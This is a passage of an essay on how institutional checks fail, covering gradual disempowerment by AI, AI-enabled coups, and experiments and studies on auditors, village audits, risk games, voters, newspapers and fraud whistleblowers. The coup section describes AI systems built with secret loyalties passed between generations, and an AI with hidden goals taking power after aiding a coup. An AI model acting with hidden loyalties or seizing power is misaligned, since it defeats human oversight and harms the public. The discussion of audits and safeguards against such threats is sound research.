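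Checks can fail together when they depend on the same source of money. A company may advertise in newspapers, donate to politicians and fund the university research that both rely on. Checks can also fail together when they depend on the same information. If a company's own safety tests miss a fault, its board, its regulator and the reporters who read the published results will all miss it. Besley and Prat's ten outlets are no better than one if none of them receives the proof.

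National rivalry may be the hardest shared cause of failure to remove. Even if legislators, regulators and editors answer to different people and are paid by different sources, they may all believe that their country must not fall behind an enemy. A foreign government does not share that loyalty, but it has rival ambitions and can seldom inspect what another country is building in secret.

### Gradual disempowerment

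Madison considered the rivalry between branches an "auxiliary" precaution. The primary control on a government, he thought, was its dependence on the people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove that dependence without any sudden takeover or plot. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
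2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that harms people, AI can pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. A failure in one system spreads to others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion, which makes them richer still.
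6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

A state that raises $700 billion a year from taxes on wages and spending would lose nearly $60 billion in a month-long general strike, so its government would have a strong reason to negotiate. If AI systems did the work and their owners paid the taxes, the same strike would cost the state almost nothing. People could still vote, but they would have lost one way to make the government respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even abusive states have so far needed human workers and soldiers, and have tended to collapse when they failed to meet people's basic needs.

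Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to hand decisions to AI, because a company that keeps people in charge would lose business to one that lets faster and cheaper AI systems decide. People might not object at first, because the economy could grow and many could live well on investments or state payments while losing influence over what the economy produces. They call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

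Oil states offer a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, compares a state funded by AI to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil and so need their citizens' labour less. The paper claims that most of these countries' citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say, which looks more like relative disempowerment. The paper argues that governments should introduce the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. But the revenue would itself make the state less dependent on its workers, the condition that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. To avoid this, citizens would need a claim on the money that the government could not easily withdraw.

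### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe, with each development reinforcing the next and no meaningful opposition. He expects people to respond to what they believe is coming, as bank customers do when a rumour of failure starts a run. Fear of losing their jobs or influence could lead them to organize, and the resulting conflict could slow, split or reverse the spread of AI well before it replaces most workers.

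Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would fail to notice and coordinate because the companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to influence the governments and culture through which people might resist. Much therefore depends on whether workers organize while employers and armies still need them, since they will have no work to withhold once AI has replaced them. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it isn't wholly reassuring, since he also thinks major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI.

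Another objection is that people could own the machines. If most households held shares in AI companies, or received a share of the taxes on them, they would keep their spending power without working. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes where the gains from automation will go as a hard economic question, and cites an argument by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib that AI is not a natural monopoly. Competition among AI suppliers might push prices down and spread the gains. But owners depend on the state to enforce their property rights. If the state confiscated their assets, people who lived entirely on investments would have no wages to fall back on, as workers do.

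*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as an existential risk only if people permanently lose any realistic means of changing the arrangements under which AI operates. A country where AI did nearly all the work would not meet this condition if voters could still replace the government and take tasks back from the machines. Evidence that AI is replacing workers therefore supports the third step of the argument but does not prove the sixth.

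Critics also ask why the people in charge would let themselves lose power if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour would be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely. If that is wrong, a small group of owners might keep control while everyone else lost it.

### Seizing power without many people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine how such a group could take power deliberately. They observe that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Soldiers have often refused to support coups. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, two senior US Justice Department officials left their posts rather than carry out President Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. A third official then carried it out, so refusal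 is a strong check only when a leader needs many people to cooperate.

The argument begins with AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking computers and planning strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of such a system, if AI became as efficient as the human brain. A leader could then replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems that would obey.

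They describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. First, AI systems may be openly loyal to one leader. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. Second, AI systems may be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and each generation would pass it on until an army bought systems that had it. Third, a few people may keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

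These routes can reinforce one another. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best systems could insert secret loyalties that no outsider had the skill to find. A coup might need only part of the armed forces, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the rest from intervening. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even close supporters with AI. This argument requires somebody who wants power and gets the chance to take it, unlike the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which nobody has to intend.

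Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when they published it, and that the first two routes also depend on governments and armies using such AI in important roles. They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup. They also note that a leader who did would have to trust the AI, because an AI that secretly had its own goals might help with the coup and then take power for itself. This risk gives even an ambitious leader some reason to hesitate.

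The number of developers matters too. Davidson and colleagues expect it to shrink, because the cost of the most advanced systems is rising, governments may merge projects, and a company that automates its own research could pull far ahead. They also list evidence against this. A dataset of the costliest AI models includes four developers from 2000 to 2020 and more than twenty since. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold each year, which helps laggards catch up. Davidson and colleagues think these trends are weaker than the pressures towards concentration. If the trends are stronger than they think, rivals would probably keep more of their power to resist.

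AI could even make refusal more reliable. A human soldier may obey an illegal order out of fear, while a developer could train a robot to refuse one every time. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse illegal orders and having outsiders audit it for secret loyalties. They believe that precautions could reduce the risk to very low levels if work begins early, but admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards. This would be harder if other people controlled some of the safeguards, so Davidson and colleagues want to divide access to the best AI among several independent groups.

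For the same reason, they want armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. This applies Madison's remedy to machines, and its value again depends on the suppliers' systems being independent. If three suppliers had built their systems on the same secretly disloyal model, an army that bought from all three would still have a single point of failure.

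## Controlled experiments on auditors, shared dangers and voters

Knowing people's incentives can suggest how a check might fail, but not how strongly people respond to those incentives. Experimenters can measure the response by changing an incentive for a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with the rest. Nobody can do this with a real catastrophe, so the evidence comes from experiments involving factory pollution, village roads, games played for money and survey questions.

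### Auditors whom polluters choose and pay

Madison thought that one branch of government should not control another's appointments or pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a similar idea on third-party auditors, outside inspectors who report whether an organization meets a standard. The two-year field experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting plants in 1996.

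Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and send a report to the state's pollution control board. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. The board trusted the reports so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality.

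The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half stayed under the ordinary system. For the others, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
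3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The four changes reduced that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend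 on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group emitted 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) less pollution than the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the board applied penalties. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Better auditing improved detection and disclosure, but plants apparently cleaned up only where they expected the board to penalize them.

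The average reduction depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them together, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped.

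In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor. The conflict of interest they found in Gujarat would also affect the outside auditors promised in the September 2026 White House accord on AI if the companies being audited choose and pay them.

The remedy is harder to transfer, because it relied on a second measurement. An engineer could sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit. Suppose an auditor certifies that a laboratory has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disastrous leak each year, when the true figure is 1 in 100. Ten years would pass without a leak about 90% of the time, so the laboratory's record would probably not reveal the auditor's mistake. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman that could help, in which an employer secretly changes something a monitor is supposed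 to notice, then sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could similarly plant a known fault in a laboratory's safety system. This would expose a lazy or dishonest auditor, but it would not show whether an honest one had missed a danger that nobody had thought of.

### Government audits and village meetings in Indonesia

People can do some of the monitoring that protects them. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, compared this approach with government audits in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with public money, typically from a grant of about $8,800. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. Its members could steal by billing for rock that never arrived, or for work their neighbours had done without pay.

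In 283 of the villages, Olken arranged for officials to learn before construction that government auditors would certainly inspect the project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. The auditors would read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Separately, in about a third of the villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the builders accounted for their spending. In another third, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Villagers in Java rarely attend such meetings without an invitation, usually from the village head.

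To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand always blows off the truck, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much material an honest builder would lose.

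In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the money spent on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2% where officials expected an audit. Estimates vary somewhat with the statistical method, but the average reduction was about eight percentage points. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that many people considered the audit agency itself corrupt, which suggests that an imperfect check can still deter some wrongdoing.

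Yet almost a fifth of the money disappeared even when an audit was certain. Auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly missing receipts and neglected procedures, which could not prove theft in court. Officials may also have switched to favouring relatives, which the auditors did not examine. The project head's relatives were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than elsewhere, though Olken considers this evidence only suggestive. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years, because the findings were more threatening to a head whom voters could soon remove. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money would have gone missing there.

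The invitations brought about 15 more people to each meeting, an increase of roughly 40%, but did not clearly reduce the total amount missing. They reduced missing labour costs by 14 to 22 percentage points, but the theft of materials continued. Olken suggests that workers came to defend their own wages, whereas the loss of some gravel cost each villager little. This is Mancur Olson's collective action problem within a single village, and protection against a remote catastrophe is more like the gravel than the wages.

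In *Monitoring Corruption*, which builds on Olken's experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) report that participation considerably reduced missing money in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that people monitor officials less when an effective government audit is already doing so. If so, adding a new check can weaken an old one, and the two together will give less protection than their separate failure rates would suggest. The policymakers and AI employees whom Yudkowsky and Soares describe may be relying on each other in the same way.

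In Java, the prospect of an audit reduced theft before the main audits took place. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those that only knew an audit was coming. But engineers could dig up a road later, and officials would still be there to face their neighbours, whereas a catastrophe may leave nobody to audit or punish. A village also gains from cutting theft by nearly a third, but the same cut in the risk of an engineered pandemic would leave most of that risk in place.

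### Games in which everyone can lose

Pichai expects humanity to unite when a danger is grave enough. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game that puts a small group in roughly that position. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and everyone saw what the others had given before the next round. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing their remaining money, depending on the version.

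A group could reach the target if everyone gave €2 in every round. The table compares that outcome with the average result if nobody gave anything.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each player keeps if all give €20 | Each player's average if nobody gives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

At a 90% risk, sharing the cost was clearly better for everyone than doing nothing, but *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half of the groups reached the target. Across the three levels of risk, most groups failed. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that many of these came close, which meant their players had paid for protection they did not receive. Each player had a reason to hold back, because anyone who gave nothing while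 the other five covered the cost would keep €40 instead of €20.

Failure at the 10% risk is weaker evidence against people's ability to cooperate. Players in a group that kept its money could expect to end up with €36 each on average, so paying €20 each to remove the danger would have been a poor bargain. Real prevention may be much cheaper relative to what is at stake. The players had to give up half their money, whereas the package that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost each American about $120 a year.

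In other ways the game was easier than real life, because the players knew the target, the odds and one another's contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when players don't know the target. Suppose, in a simplified example, that ten players will each lose €15 if their fund misses its target. If they know that the target is €150 and the fund contains €149, the player who adds the last euro saves herself €15. If the target could be anywhere between €100 and €200, with every amount equally likely, an extra euro reduces the chance of missing it by one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the player who pays.

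In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, most groups of ten avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range in which it lay. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity harmed cooperation much less. The collapse is troubling for new technologies, because nobody knows which experiment or AI system would cross the threshold. It is another reason to fund research that narrows the range, since that might make cooperation easier even if it did not directly reduce the danger.

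Delay weakened cooperation too. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a later game from Milinski's group, in which players again started with €40 each. If a group gave away more than half of its money, every member received a €45 bonus, so a player who gave half would finish with about €65. Players cooperated less if they had to wait several weeks for the bonus, and less still if the benefit went to future generations instead. Much of the benefit of preventing an extinction would also go to people not yet born.

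In the game described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but cooperative players became more likely to keep investing after their group had fallen behind. This suggests that international negotiations can be useful even if they don't persuade any sceptics.

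In all these games, though, generous players can make up for a selfish one by paying more. They cannot do so in the race that Tan models, where a single developer that refuses to stop may ruin everyone. The games also make each player share the loss, whereas a company or government may impose most of the harm on outsiders. And the temptation to defect over €40 is tiny compared with the prospect of a fortune or a decisive military advantage. High stakes might make people more careful as well as greedier, so the success rates cannot be used as forecasts.

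### Whether voters will pay for preparation

Bechtel and Mannino (2021) report in *Ready When the Big One Comes?* that US federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on disaster relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. Politicians may prefer relief because its benefits are immediate and visible, but also because voters want it. To find out whether voters do, Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million between preparing for disasters and helping victims afterwards.

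Bechtel and Mannino randomly assigned people to three groups. One read only a short introduction about the damage natural disasters cause, and on average gave $44.4 million to preparedness. The second also read that, according to experts, better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This group gave $5.25 million (about 12%) more. The third read about the kinds of relief the government can provide, which made no clear difference. They infer that people already think of relief as the normal response and underestimate what preparation can achieve.

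In another experiment, the same people considered a proposed dam that would save about $20 million each time a river flooded, roughly once every ten years. Average support on a ten-point scale was 6.3 when the dam cost $14 million and about 6.8 when it cost $2 million. The lower price increased support among both Republicans and Democrats, as did the information about Katrina in the budget question.

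Bechtel and Mannino also examined whether people learn from disasters they have lived through. They found no consistent link between support for preparedness and personal exposure, whether they measured exposure by people's own accounts or by records of damage and injuries in their counties. Patient people were more supportive. These comparisons are not experimental, so they cannot rule out an effect of experience, but they are evidence against the hope that a small disaster will by itself persuade voters to prepare for a larger one. The results are also mildly encouraging about dangers nobody has experienced, since information changed people's views whether or not a disaster had affected them.

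Facts about benefits therefore have some influence, but a limited one. People who had just read that preparation could have prevented 93% of Katrina's cost still put slightly less than half of the budget into it. They were also spending imaginary money, so they faced no tax rise, and no opponent disputed the figures. Bechtel and Mannino did not test whether the effect lasted until an election. Healy and Malhotra, among others, have found that voters reward politicians for relief.

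Advocates of preventing an unprecedented catastrophe would have a harder case to make. They cannot cite a past hurricane with a known cost, and their estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk may rest on judgement, as Shulman and Thornley's does. An honest campaign would have to admit that uncertainty, which Bechtel and Mannino's respondents never had to weigh.

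## Statistical studies of elections, newspapers and exposed fraud

Bechtel and Mannino's respondents divided an imaginary budget, and their answers had no effect on any election. To study how voters and newspapers behave when the stakes are real, researchers use records such as election returns, relief payments and lawsuits. They can't assign disasters or newspaper closures at random, so each study needs another way to separate cause from coincidence, which economists call an identification strategy.

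### How Americans voted after disasters

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combines records for nearly every US county of votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, damage from natural disasters, and federal spending in the three years before each election. It divides the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes. On average, the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. It spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief before the 1988 election, but only 5 cents before the 2004 election, even counting grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism.

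Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself at other elections and removed the national swing in each year, so a county that always votes Republican or floods every spring could not create a false link between spending and votes. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. By a related calculation, it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

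Counties received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point they had given the president's party at the previous election, so relief did not go only where the need was greatest. Healy and Malhotra allowed for this by including the previous result in their calculation. Their method could still give a misleading result if a government sent money to a county because it sensed that the county was turning in its favour.

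They also estimated what preparedness is worth:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with a 0.105% fall in disaster damage in the next cycle.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the fall was worth about $49.4 million.
3. The extra 1% of spending cost about $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.
4. A flood wall keeps working after that. Allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear a year, Healy and Malhotra put the total value of a dollar at about $15.

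The first step has a wide margin of error, which produces a range of about $3 to $27 when carried through the remaining steps. The estimate is also an average, and an additional dollar would probably save less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of $4 to $15. Even at the low end of these ranges, preparedness saves several times what it costs, yet a president who invested in it gained no votes.

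Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters fail to reward preparedness spending. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which counts against the explanation that the benefits arrive under a later president. They did not respond to especially large projects either. Relief spending won votes only when it was paid to individuals, and not when it went to shared purposes such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so whether voters would reward a president who paid for their storm shutters can't be determined from the data. Protection against a catastrophe is nearly always a shared good, like debris removal.

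The pattern also appears in France and Germany. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2023) found that prevention plans considerably reduced the damage that disasters did to French towns' budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for them at re-election. Voters did reward investment in general and lower debt. After the German floods of 2021, incumbents who promised money for reconstruction gained votes, according to the JOP Blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*. Support for the Green Party rose nationwide for a few weeks and then returned to its earlier level.

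### Whether voters would reward preparation they knew about

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) dispute this in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. In a national survey experiment, they found that the public was as interested in preparedness as in relief, and that both the public and state legislators were open to spending more on preparedness. Information about past losses could persuade people to support preparedness, even without forecasts of future damage. But the legislators reported paying less attention to voters' wishes about preparedness than about relief.

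*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports that, after learning what their state spent and what disasters had cost it, respondents to that survey wanted it to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief. The legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness.

Gilens and colleagues ran their own survey of 2,932 American adults in 2021. When asked whether the government should put prevention or relief first, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. The survey also described an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Compared with a governor who had not increased spending, one who spent on prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as one who spent on relief. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's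 minds, found much the same priorities. *Prevention or relief* (2026), an experiment with a fictional town facing a flood, also found no general preference for relief. Participants preferred prevention if the townspeople tended to ignore government policies, apparently because such people seemed less deserving of help afterwards.

These surveys and the election studies measure different things, so their results can both be right. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent. In a real election, a voter who wants stronger levees can't reward a president for levees she has never heard of, but she knows about a relief cheque addressed to her. The surveys contradict the inference that voters don't care. Healy and Malhotra mention ignorance as a possible explanation, but they had no measure of news coverage to test it.

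Some indirect evidence suggests that voters' ignorance is the cause. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. The Democrats held the presidency at the time, and their change in vote share from the previous election to 2000 was about 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. But the government chose the communities, which may have differed from others in other ways. Voters also ignored large projects, which should be easier to notice than small ones, and this counts against the ignorance explanation.

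Referendums avoid the problem, because the ballot paper describes the policy. Gilens and colleagues found 11 disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such measures over a similar period. Eleven cases are too few for this difference to be meaningful, but the result suggests that voters are no less willing to approve prevention than other public spending. Similarly, in November 2025, 70.5% of Texas voters supported spending $1 billion a year for 20 years on water supply and flood control (Lee, 2025, *Texas voters agree to spend more money on flood control*).

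Four months earlier, however, floods in Texas had killed at least 135 people, and memories of a disaster fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The polls asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. After an earlier disaster, Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began to improve the levees around New Orleans and expected to finish in 1978, but the work was still incomplete when Katrina struck in 2005.

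If voters reward disaster relief but not preparation, politicians have the same incentive to favor relief whether voters are indifferent to preparation or uninformed about it. The remedy depends on which is true, because reporting can inform people but may do little for those who don't care.

### Famine and the press

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier essays that famines do not occur in functioning democracies with a free press. He reasoned that newspapers show the government where people are going hungry, and elections give it a reason to respond. His main comparison is between India and China. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed between two and three million people. Independent India has had severe droughts and food shortages but no famine on that scale. China, which had no opposition parties or free newspapers, had a famine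 between 1958 and 1961 that killed about 30 million people by the estimate Sen uses. Local officials had exaggerated their harvests, and no independent reporters could correct them, so the central government believed it had far more grain than it did.

Critics of the claim that democracy prevents famine, such as Alex de Waal and Olivier Rubin, point to deadly hunger under elected governments, including those of Sudan in the late 1980s, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can reply that these were small famines or weak democracies, but the claim becomes unfalsifiable if they decide what counts as a famine or a democracy only after seeing who died. It is also hard to isolate democracy's effect by comparing countries, because democracies tend to be richer and more peaceful, and both conditions prevent famine.

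Sen himself recognized that Indian newspapers and opposition parties could make a famine politically ruinous, but that children dying of malnutrition in a normal year did not make headlines. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that ordinary poverty and poor health care caused more deaths in India than in China, and that every eight years these extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine.

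*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) tested the mechanism within a single democracy, using data on 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. It tested whether state governments gave out more food after bad harvests, and more relief after floods damaged crops, when more of their people read newspapers. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between states and for changes that affected the whole country in the same year. States with higher newspaper circulation responded more. When food production fell by 10%, public food distribution rose by about 1% in a state with median circulation and by about 2.3% in a state at the 75th percentile. Newspapers in regional languages accounted for most of the effect, possibly because they carried the local news that state politicians feared.

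The comparison is better than Sen's, but it isn't an experiment. States with many newspaper readers may also have better-organized voters or more capable officials, either of which could speed up relief without newspapers. The study is also about relief, which politicians already have reason to provide, so it doesn't show that newspapers make governments prepare for a disaster that hasn't started.

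### When coverage disappears

*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines whether companies commit more violations after a local newspaper closes. It uses records of violations that government agencies penalized at factories and other facilities of listed US companies, and compares changes at facilities that had lost a local newspaper with changes at facilities that had not. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

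A declining local economy could have closed the newspaper and also tempted managers to cut corners, but Heese and colleagues found that local economic conditions did not explain the result. The number of violations rose slightly, while penalties rose much more, which suggests that offences became more serious. The true effect may be larger, because the records include only violations that officials caught, and officials may catch fewer when no reporter is passing on neighbours' complaints.

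Even where newspapers and broadcasters survive, their attention is limited. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. The worst disasters attract more coverage and more relief, so it is hard to tell whether coverage causes relief. The study therefore looked at disasters that coincided with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games. It found that the United States was less likely to send help during the Games. Lost coverage is the likely reason, because the Games have no bearing on how badly disaster victims need help. A disaster during the Olympics needed roughly three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of receiving American relief.

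The type of disaster mattered even more for coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on US television news. The newer *Transnational Natural Disaster Reporting* measures how much coverage rises worldwide in the days after a disaster begins. It too finds the largest increases for events such as earthquakes and wildfires, and smaller ones for storms, floods and extreme temperatures.

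When a flood happens during the Olympics, all the outlets neglect it at once because their audiences want to watch the races. Besley and Prat's model does not cover this kind of neglect, because nobody is paying the outlets to ignore the flood.

Advertisers can also influence what newspapers leave out. Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, studied how US newspapers covered car safety recalls. Recalls are a useful test of this influence because they are public and dated, so every newspaper could have reported them, and because readers want to know about faulty cars while manufacturers would prefer that newspapers not report them. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly.

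Beattie and colleagues found that the bias was weaker where newspapers competed with one another for readers, as Besley and Prat's model predicts. It was stronger where websites competed with them for advertising, presumably because a newspaper that is losing advertisers is more reluctant to offend the rest. They also report suggestive evidence that less coverage led to more road deaths. The link between advertising and reduced coverage does not prove that advertisers put pressure on newspapers, because a carmaker may advertise heavily in towns where its cars are popular and its reputation is good, and recalls may seem less newsworthy there.

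### Who exposed corporate fraud

Wrongdoing is sometimes exposed by someone other than the institutions meant to detect it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected 216 cases of alleged fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, which lawyers file after almost any scandal that hurts a share price, and identified who first exposed each case.

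| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Media | 13% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

Employees exposed the same share of frauds as auditors and the SEC (the federal agency responsible for honest markets) combined, although employees had no duty to police markets or examine accounts. Financial analysts, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) and others exposed much of the rest. No single group exposed as much as a fifth of the cases, so a company that silenced one group would still have faced the others.

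Dyck and colleagues attribute this pattern to access and incentives. Employees already know what is happening inside the company, while outsiders have to find out. But in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing important responsibilities as a result of speaking out. Money also influenced whether employees spoke out. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers, typically 15% to 30%. Such rewards are most often available in health care, because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The study uses this comparison to estimate the effect of rewards, but hospitals and drug companies also differ from other businesses in other ways. For journalists, reputation seems to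 have been enough of an incentive in large cases but not in small ones.

These shares describe only frauds that somebody exposed. In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that only about a third of frauds are detected in ordinary times. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. These companies had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny. If they had been about as honest as other companies, the additional frauds found among them show how many normally escape notice.

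### Why a first catastrophe may be different

In most of these studies, the check took effect only after harm had begun. Indian newspapers reported hunger after a harvest had failed, when grain could still reach people over the following months. Carmakers recalled cars after defects had appeared. Dyck and colleagues describe employees who exposed frauds that had already taken place. A late response is tolerable when the early harm is small compared with what follows. It would be useless against an engineered virus that was already spreading in several countries when the first reporter heard of it.

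Exposing only a third of frauds may also be tolerable, because the economy survives what investors lose on the rest. That rate would be far too low for laboratory projects that could kill millions, as would a partial reduction like the fall in theft in Java.

Voters and researchers also lack evidence when events are rare. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the value of preparedness because floods and storms damage much of the country in every election cycle. There is no comparable record for the measures Shulman and Thornley propose.

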